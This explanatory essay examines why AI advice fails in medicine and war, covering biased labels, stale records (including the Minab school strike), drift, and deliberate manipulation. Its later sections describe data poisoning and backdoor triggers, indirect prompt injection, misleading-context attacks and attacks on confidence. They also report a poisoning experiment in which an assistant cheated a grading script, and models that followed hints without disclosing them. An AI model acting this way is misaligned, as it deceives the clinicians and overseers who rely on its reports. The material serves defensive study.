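Rare cases are harder still. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, five of whom have an unusual immune disorder, and the model is wrong about all five. These errors lower its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Even examined separately, five cases are too few to show how the model should change. London's approach would work again if the hospital pooled records with others until it had several hundred such patients, but a commander facing a new enemy has no comparable records to pool.

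Testing shows how well a system did on certain cases, but people still have to judge which future cases are similar enough for the result to apply. For next month's sepsis patients, common sense is usually enough. For cyclones, people needed a theory to explain why storms from another ocean were a better guide than equally deep storms outside the tropics. In a first nuclear crisis, there are no results to extend and no theory for extending them, so a president can treat an adviser's estimate of a 30% chance of attack as little more than a possibility to investigate by other means.

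## Errors and gaps in the data

When no theory supports a prediction, the prediction is only as good as the records behind it. Developers train an AI system that advises on sepsis on the records of past patients, and the hospital then gives it the current patient's record. A fault in the training data affects the advice for every similar patient, and usually only the developer can correct it. A fault in the current patient's record, such as a mistyped temperature, may affect only that patient, and the doctor can often check it at the bedside.

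Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, uses a calculator for lung cancer risk to illustrate the difference between flaws in the training data and gaps in a person's own record. A model trained only on Americans may be wrong about a woman from Delhi who grew up malnourished in heavily polluted air, because few Americans have had such a childhood. The model may also be wrong about an adopted man who doesn't know his family's medical history. Many programs still produce an answer for him, though a less reliable one. Reiter wants systems to tell users about both problems.

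Some measurement errors affect both the records a model is trained on and the new data it is given later. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others, and their readings appear in both kinds of data. An error that stays constant may do little harm. If a ward's thermometers always read half a degree too high, a model trained on their readings learns to account for the error, and its predictions get worse when the hospital buys accurate thermometers.

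The table lists six common faults, with invented examples.

| Fault | Data affected | Example | Would the system's stated confidence reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Training | Doctors missed half of the sepsis cases | No, although random mistakes lower confidence |
| Substitute labels | Training | The label records antibiotic orders, not infections | No |
| Missing groups | Training | The records include no newborns | Sometimes, if the new patient's record looks unusual |
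| Outcomes seen only for some people | Training | The hospital tested only patients who looked ill | No |
| Stale records | Mostly case | The medication list is a year old | Only if the system takes the record's age into account |
| Another system's errors | Both | A dictation program entered the wrong dose | Only if the first system passes on its doubts |

### Wrong labels and missing groups

Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a certain record have sepsis, but doctors at the training hospitals diagnosed only half of those cases. The model learns a risk of 15%. A doctor who trusts that figure and uses the 20% threshold from the sepsis example will wait when she should treat. Held-out test data would not expose the error, because the same doctors labelled the test patients and would have recorded sepsis in 15% of those with this record, matching the model's prediction.

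Random mistakes instead move the model's predictions towards 50%. If clerks entered the wrong label for a random tenth of all patients, the model would learn a risk of 34% for this group and 10% for patients who never have sepsis. It would seem less certain, but the added doubt would look like ordinary chance. Mistakes in medical records are often not random, because the diagnosis a doctor writes down can depend on local resources and on assumptions about the patient. The errors may therefore be concentrated in particular hospitals or groups.

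A model can sometimes detect that a patient belongs to a group missing from its training data. If the training cases are all American adults, a newborn's pulse and weight will be unlike any of theirs, and a method that becomes less certain with distance from the training cases should report high uncertainty. It may not do so for a woman from Delhi. Her age, smoking history and education could match those of thousands of Americans, and if the model has no variable for childhood nutrition or air pollution, nothing in her record distinguishes her from them.

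### Health spending as a substitute for illness

Developers often cannot obtain a label for what they care about, so they use something easier to measure. The best-known example comes from American programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, and many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted a patient's future health costs on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

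The researchers had the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because American health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of unequal access to care. The algorithm learned this pattern correctly, so it gave Black patients scores that were too low for their needs.

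Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking accuracy by race would not have uncovered the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would also have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. An insurer could reasonably have used the same scores to plan next year's budget. They were wrong only as a measure of need, because the label, cost,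 did not suit the decision they were used for.

Changing the label reduced the racial disparity. When the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the models predicted total cost and 26.7% if they predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced that excess by 84%. In 2020 Congress requested a federal review of health algorithms that use race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

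Giving a model more information may not make up for a poor label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that an extra variable can make decisions worse if it is associated with the label and the real outcome in opposite directions. For example, people who live far from a clinic might be slightly sicker than others but cost much less because they seldom go. A model trained on costs would predict them more accurately by using distance, but it would give these sicker people lower risk scores.

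### Outcomes that nobody observed

Some labels are missing because of earlier decisions. A program that predicts reoffending before trial can learn only from defendants whom judges released, since nobody knows whether the others would have reoffended. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants with the same record, and 15 of the 60 reoffend. The program learns a risk of 25%. Across all 100, the true rate could be as low as 15%, if none of the detained 40 would have reoffended, or as high as 55%, if all of them would. Nothing in the program's data reveals this uncertainty, because 25% is the correct rate for the released defendants.

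Cases from a more lenient judge might narrow the range of possible reoffending rates, but more cases from the same judges would not. If the court assigns cases at random, and this judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants and 27 of those released reoffend, the true rate if all 100 were released must be between 27% and 37%. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences in leniency among New York judges in a similar way.

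In medicine, treatment can hide what would have happened without it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records that learned pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent such a patient home because the model predicted a low risk would withhold the care that kept the risk low.

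### An outdated record in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, southern Iran. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike.

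The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show the two as parts of one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the location as a military facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relies largely on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's investigation.

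Sources told CNN that the databases carried warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later.

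These two accounts are compatible. An age warning shows that a record may be wrong. The analyst's note would have shown how this record was wrong, but it did not reach the people preparing the strike. When a large share of the records on a target list are ten years old, age warnings do little to distinguish a school's record from the many old ones that are still accurate, but they do identify which sites need rechecking before a strike.

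The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Investigators reportedly found that staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the data in the system and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software had failed.

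The public evidence does not show that the software malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people were responsible. The head of Central Command has said that humans make the final decision about what to attack. If the reports of overreliance are correct, the staff wrongly assumed that a program that merges records also checks them. The evidence that the record was outdated is stronger than the evidence of overreliance, because anyone can compare the satellite images, while the reports of overreliance rest on anonymous accounts of an unpublished investigation.

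A preliminary military inquiry reportedly attributed the Iran school strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. The investigating officer submitted a fuller report in April, but Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more study. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

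### One system's error as another's input

Another incident from the same war shows how a mistake can gain authority as it passes from one step to the next. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes this account to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was.

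Formatting the chatbot's answer as a standard report added no evidence, but it removed the signs that would have made a reader cautious and gave officers reason to assume that someone had already checked it. An officer who had seen the original answer might have asked for the cargo manifest.

A system's confidence estimate usually covers only its own step. Suppose one program identifies cargo correctly 90% of the time, and another accurately summarises 95% of the findings it receives. If their errors are independent, and an error in the summary never corrects one in the finding, the final report is right about 86% of the time. The second program's reported confidence of 95% could be accurate for its summary, but a commander would have to know about both steps to work out the lower figure. The two programs may also share weaknesses, in which case using one to check the other would catch few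 mistakes.

### How performance decays

Even a model built on faultless records becomes less accurate if conditions later change. A hospital's patients may change, as when it opens a cancer ward. The same symptoms may start to mean something else, as a cough did when COVID-19 arrived. Or the hospital may start recording data differently, for example after buying a new blood analyser.

An AI system's advice can also change the data it is later trained on. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent 20 of the 30 expected cases. The records will show only 10 cases. If the developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for treatment, it will give similar patients a 10% risk. If doctors then wait to give those patients antibiotics, 30 of every 100 will develop sepsis.

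The widely quoted figure that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers applied four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather. They repeatedly trained each model on a year of past data and tested it at a later date without retraining it. Performance declined with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly.

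The 91% figure is good evidence that developers should not assume a model will stay accurate, but it does not mean that 91% of the AI systems in use are failing. The researchers did not draw their datasets at random from real deployments, and they deliberately left out the retraining that many organisations do. The percentage counts slight and severe declines in performance equally. The 128 results are also not independent, because the four models trained on each dataset faced the same changes. None of the four model types was a large language model.

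In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) tested whether models from an earlier period were still the best available for 1,010 prediction tasks, which they defined using 242 health outcomes between 2015 and 2020. They found a shift across the whole population in only 9.7% of the tasks, but 93.0% of all tasks had a shift in at least one subgroup of patients. An algorithm searched for these subgroups, so the higher figure does not imply that most patients received worse predictions, but it suggests that a stable average can hide a decline for some patients.

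How much a model appears to deteriorate over time depends on which aspect of its performance people measure. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed models built from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals. Over the next nine years, the models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk but increasingly overstated that risk. This would have made little difference to a hospital that used the models only to decide whom to see first, but a hospital that treated everyone above a fixed probability would have treated more and more patients needlessly.

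### Dates, sources and machine-written text

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cut-off. Without a search tool, it has no information about a treatment guideline published later. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that a model's information about a subject often corresponds to an earlier date than the official cut-off. One reason is that a recent copy of the web contains a lot of old text. If the training data includes a hundred pages that repeat a guideline from 2021 and three that describe its replacement, the model may confidently recommend the old treatment.

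Many systems now search for documents before they answer. This helps with outdated knowledge, but it also adds any errors in the documents to the case data. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six language models on more than 1,200 questions, on subjects that included drug doses, and supplied documents in which the answer had been altered. The models abandoned a correct answer for the false one in the document over 60% of the time. They did so less often when they had been confident in their own answer or when the false one was far from the truth, so a dose that was wrong by a plausible amount was the hardest to catch. Newer models may resist such errors better, but they cannot ignore every document that contradicts them, because the search is meant to correct outdated knowledge. Attackers can also plant false documents.

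A growing share of the text on the web is written by language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models, each on text written by the one before. Quality declined from one generation to the next, and rare content tended to disappear first, because a sample can miss it by chance. If one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, a sample of 1,000 machine-written texts has a 37% chance of not mentioning it at all. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the disease to learn from, so the text it writes for the next model won't mention the disease either.

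In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that model collapse did not occur when developers kept the original human text and added machine-written text to it. Developers also deliberately train models on selected machine-written text, and models have continued to improve. A more immediate problem for a decision-maker is false corroboration. Ten websites may give the same wrong dose because the same model wrote all ten pages. A system that treats them as independent sources will be far too confident, and so will a doctor who checks its answer by opening three of the links.

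### Documentation and unfamiliar cases

A system's confidence reveals few of these faults, so people have to look for them in other ways. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every dataset should come with written answers to a standard set of questions about who collected the data and why, whom the data describe, how the labels were produced, which uses are unsuitable and who will keep the data up to date. A doctor who learned from such a document that the hospitals that supplied the training data had treated no newborns would know not to use the system for them. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) adds the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

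Documentation takes little work and is most useful for missing groups and substitute labels, because the developer usually knows what the label is and where the records came from. It is less useful against mistakes nobody has noticed. A general description also can't show that one record among thousands is out of date, so each record needs its own date. The records used in the Iran campaign carried warnings about their age, so documentation was not enough when commanders were in a hurry. A stricter system could withhold a fixed target until someone had confirmed it with a recent image. Commanders would presumably have resisted this because it would have slowed the opening strikes.

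A system can also flag inputs that look unlike its training data. Tomsett and colleagues imagine a program that identifies enemy vehicles from camera images and has learned to rely on their camouflage. If the enemy introduces a new pattern, the image won't resemble the training data, and a well-designed program should warn the analyst. But if the enemy paints a familiar pattern on a different type of vehicle, the image looks ordinary and the program misidentifies the vehicle with high confidence. An explanation that highlighted the camouflage could help an analyst who knew that any vehicle might carry it.

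A flag for cases unlike the training data can help with missing groups and garbled inputs, but not with wrong labels, substitute labels or an outdated record in the usual format. False alarms also make it less useful. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are unlike the training cases, and the flag catches 90% of them but also goes off for 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 patients, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495. Only about 15% of the warnings are correct, and busy doctors may start to ignore them.

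### Audits by subgroup and monitoring for drift

An audit by subgroup compares a system's performance for different kinds of patient. One common standard, equalised odds, requires the system to catch the same share of true cases and have the same false-alarm rate in each group (*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, 2026). Such an audit can expose a missing group that an average conceals. However, auditors usually rely on the label to determine which cases are true. For the spending algorithm, an audit using the label would have tested whether it identified expensive patients equally well in both groups.

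Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had a separate measure of health. Finding it may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for detecting biased labels and choosing better ones. Its developers tried the method on the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. The method compares existing labels, so it could not have helped if the health system had recorded only costs.

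A system's error rate is also hard to estimate for small groups of patients. If a hospital divides 10,000 patients by five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and four main illnesses, the 200 groups would have an average of 50 patients each, and many would have far fewer. If the system is wrong about two patients in a group of 20, its true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Hospital records may misstate or omit a patient's race, which puts people in the wrong group.

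Drift monitoring means checking repeatedly whether a system's inputs or results have changed since its developers tested it. Inputs are available immediately, so a hospital could notice within days that its new analyser gives higher lactate readings. But a change in inputs may not matter, and the meaning of an input can change while its values stay the same. Outcomes are a more direct test but take longer to collect. Suppose ten patients a week receive a score of 30%, and the true rate among them falls to 20%. After ten weeks, the hospital would see about 20 cases instead of the predicted 30, a difference just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. It could then recalibrate the scores, but it would already have used the wrong ones for a hundred patients.

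Monitoring an AI adviser's performance and monitoring its input data cannot replace each other. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared, and found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect that the images had changed. How well direct tests of the images worked depended heavily on how many images were available. Outcomes can also make a good adviser look bad when treatment prevents the illness it predicted.

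Armed forces have fewer outcomes to monitor, but they have a procedure for reviewing them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Analysts normally carry out a battle damage assessment in three stages after a notable strike. In the Minab case, they finished the first two within a week, according to Cohen's sources. The third, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

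## Deliberate manipulation of AI advice

An AI system's past performance is a much weaker guide to its future accuracy when an adversary is trying to mislead it. Outdated records and wrong labels are accidental, but an adversary looks for a case in which the system will make an error. If a hospital finds that an AI adviser was wrong about 5% of randomly drawn patients, it can expect a similar rate among similar patients next month. That rate does not limit how likely the adviser is to be wrong about a patient whose record someone has altered, because that person did not choose the alteration at random.

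### Average and worst-case error

Suppose *f*(*x*) is the system's advice for a patient with record *x*, *y* is the right answer, and ℓ is the loss when the two differ. E is the average over patients. The two kinds of error are then:

average error = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

worst-case error = E[max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

Here *δ* is a change to the record, and the maximum is taken over every change the adversary can make, including no change. Researchers often assume that the adversary can shift each input by at most a small amount, *ε*. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average error is the share of patients the system gets wrong, and the worst-case error is the share it would get wrong under at least one of these changes.

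| | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the input | Chance | An adversary, within stated limits |
| How to estimate it | Test a random sample | Search for the most harmful change |
| Of 100 patients, the system is wrong about 5, and a small change would make it wrong about 60 more | 5% | 65% |

Testing more randomly chosen patients makes the estimate of average error more precise. Worst-case error is harder to estimate because researchers usually do so by attacking the system themselves. A more skilful attacker may succeed where they fail, so the largest error they find is only a lower limit on the worst case. An adversary who can also choose the patient needs only one for whom the attack works.

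### How small changes add up

Suppose the sepsis adviser calculates the log-odds of sepsis, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.05 and adding the results to a constant. Patients typically differ by about 1 on each input, so a change of 0.02 is too small to notice. An adversary who lowers every input by 0.02 lowers the log-odds by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1. This reduces an estimated risk of 30% (log-odds of −0.85) to about 14% (log-odds of −1.85). With the harms assumed earlier, the doctor's treatment threshold is 20%, so she now waits rather than treating. If the true risk is 30%, her expected loss is 1.2 units instead of 0.7.

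Random errors of the same size would have little effect because most of them would cancel out. If each input were equally likely to be 0.02 too high or too low, the log-odds would typically move by about 0.03, and the reported risk by less than one percentage point. The adversary's changes add up because they all push the log-odds in the same direction. In any linear model, the largest possible shift is *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so it grows with the number of inputs.

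A model with fewer inputs is less exposed to this kind of attack. If the adviser used ten inputs with a weight of 0.5 each, lowering them all by 0.02 would reduce the 30% only to 28%. But a single false laboratory value that was two units too low would reduce it to 14%, and the false value could pass for an ordinary result. Image models are far more exposed because an attacker can slightly change hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Neural networks are not linear, but they often respond almost linearly to very small changes.

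### Four points of attack

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a system make a mistake. Data poisoning means planting material in training data, or in the sources a system searches, to change its outputs. An adversary can also feed false signals to the sensors that supply a system's data.

| Manipulation | What the adversary must control | How a user might notice |
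|---|---|---|
| Altered input | The record or image in one case | A fresh measurement gives a different value |
| Planted training data | Text or records that the developer will collect | Errors cluster around one subject or one odd feature |
| Planted document | A web page or note that the system will read | The answer changes when the system runs without the document |
| Deceived sensor | Objects or signals within the sensor's range | A different kind of sensor disagrees |

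Physical deception can be especially hard to detect from the data, because the sensor accurately records what is in front of it. Suppose that in tests, 95% of the vehicles a system identifies as tanks are tanks. An enemy then parks 30 inflatable decoys among 10 real tanks, and the system flags all 40. Only 25% of its identifications are correct, although nobody has tampered with the software or the images. A heat sensor might expose the decoys.

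*Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a report on nuclear security, lists ways machine learning can fail, including through physical objects that mislead a system. Researchers had demonstrated every attack on the list in academic settings, but Sample and Eggers warn that not all are viable in operation, and they give no success rates.

### Poisoned medical training data

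In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that the 2,000 machine-written articles this required cost five dollars to generate, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have detected the problem.

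The attack was cheap and hard to detect, but its measured effect was modest. If the 4.8% increase is relative, the attacked model produced about 105 harmful statements for every 100 it would have produced otherwise. Tangermann's headline that the whole model becomes compromised greatly overstates this effect.

Oermann's team also built a program that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between medical concepts. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, the program caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. Attackers could also target the graph itself. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether someone could use a language model to corrupt knowledge graphs built from the medical literature.

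The number of poisoned examples in the training data may matter more than their share of it. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies, many of which concerned backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain feature, the trigger. Between 100 and 500 poisoned examples were often enough to plant a backdoor, which then usually worked on at least 60% of inputs with the trigger. In a collection of a million images, 250 examples are 0.025%. The studies took place in laboratories, and many used standard test data rather than medical records.

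An adversary with access to a finished model can insert false information without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model therefore has to trust everyone who could have changed the file.

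### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

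Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the training data cannot show which of the two goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

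*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

*L* is the strength of the backdoor, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data instead leaves it at 0.03.

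The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, compared with 4.3% without this training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, that model's rate was only 4.5%, so a test without the grading-script instruction would have missed the problem.

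The effect was larger in an image classifier whose poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". After training without clean versions of those digits, the network classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised this to 60.5%, and the network almost never made the mistake on digits without the patch.

A hospital could therefore test a batch of data by itself, find it harmless, and then create a backdoor by merging it with good data. The evidence so far comes from small models and from poisoned data that the researchers designed. Almost all the language-model experiments adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Clean data can also weaken poisoning, as it did in earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source before merging datasets. Removing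 the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried, but they have not tested this defence against an attacker who hides the trigger.

### One misleading sentence

An attacker can poison a source that an AI system reads while answering without having access to the system's training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the system in a web page or clinical note. According to the paper, this risk is often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that search documents or carry out tasks.

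Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured how much a single added sentence can harm language models' answers. They gave three models 8,627 multiple-choice questions, each in five versions. One version was unchanged. The other four ended with an extra sentence that supported either the right answer or a wrong one, by offering medical evidence for it or simply asserting that it was correct.

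| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answers that did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 87% |

The last column, which comes from a subset of 1,153 questions, adds to the evidence from Afolabi and colleagues that models often follow a hint without mentioning it in their explanations. When the sentence was a bare assertion, between 61% and 88% of the answers that did not mention it had adopted the wrong option. When the sentence offered false evidence, between 2% and 15% of such answers had done so. A doctor who sees only the answer would not know which kind of sentence the model had been given, if any.

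The sentence's effect depended heavily on its apparent source. A bare assertion moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority, 53 when it had no stated source, and only 4 when it seemed to come from the patient. The model's caution about patients' claims protects against their mistakes, but an adversary who can imitate a consultant's note can still have a large influence on its advice.

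Linzmayer and Elhadad also used another language model to detect signs of outside influence. It caught 78% of the corrupted decisions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, when it had guidance on what to look for and access to gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning. It caught at most 32% when it had access only to a model's answer, and the companies that sell the leading models withhold the full reasoning. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers developed the guidance from the same data. The questions were also tidier than real records, in which a false statement might be among hundreds of true ones.

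### Attacks on confidence

An adversary can attack a system's confidence estimate as well as its advice, so a manipulated system may not seem unsure to the doctor using it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower a system's reported uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it until people disregard the system. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a program that uses uncertainty to judge whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raised the uncertainty could make the program reject sufficient data.

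In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered photographs so that image classifiers became less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. The classifiers' answers did not change, so anyone monitoring accuracy would have seen nothing unusual. After the strongest attack on one network, almost all of its most confident 20% of answers were wrong. This attack required full access to the network and knowledge of the right answers, but weaker versions worked without access to its internals. Ensembles were also vulnerable, although larger ones resisted better.

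A warning about unfamiliar inputs can fail in the same way. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows examples in which an attack made an ensemble more than 90% confident in wrong answers about images from outside its training domain, even though the ensemble had been trained to resist adversarial inputs.

More recent systems have the same weakness. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four models that answer questions about images. They changed each colour value by at most about 3% of its range and rejected any change that altered a single word of the answer. They tested each model with seven ways of estimating confidence on three sets of questions, making 84 combinations. In 83 of them, wrong answers got higher confidence than right ones more often than not.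 The attacker in these tests knew which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge still reversed the ranking for both of the methods tested, though less completely.

Such attacks can defeat abstention, in which a system declines to answer and passes the case to a human. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers under normal conditions. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 74% to 18%, which was worse than accepting every answer, since half of all answers were right.

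The evidence is weaker for confidence that a language model states in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested the effect of adding typos, synonyms and extra phrases to questions, including medical ones. These changes reduced average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or counterproductive. But the study used older models, and its attacks aimed only to lower confidence, so it does not show that an adversary can make a doubtful answer sound certain.

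*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that when a user kept challenging reasoning models' answers, the models reported around 93% to 95% confidence whether they were right or wrong. With some models, an adversary who induces a wrong answer may therefore not need to do anything more to make the model report high confidence in it.

### What the defences guarantee

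| Defence | What it guarantees | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No fixed limit on error, but usually fewer errors under familiar attacks | Adversaries whose methods resemble those used in training |
| Certified bound | No change within a stated size can move the result beyond a stated limit | Anyone who stays within that size, even with full knowledge of the model |
| Provenance check | The material came from the named source, and nobody altered it on the way | Outsiders who cannot get into the source |
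| Independent corroboration | The adversary has to corrupt a second source as well | Anyone who cannot reach that source |

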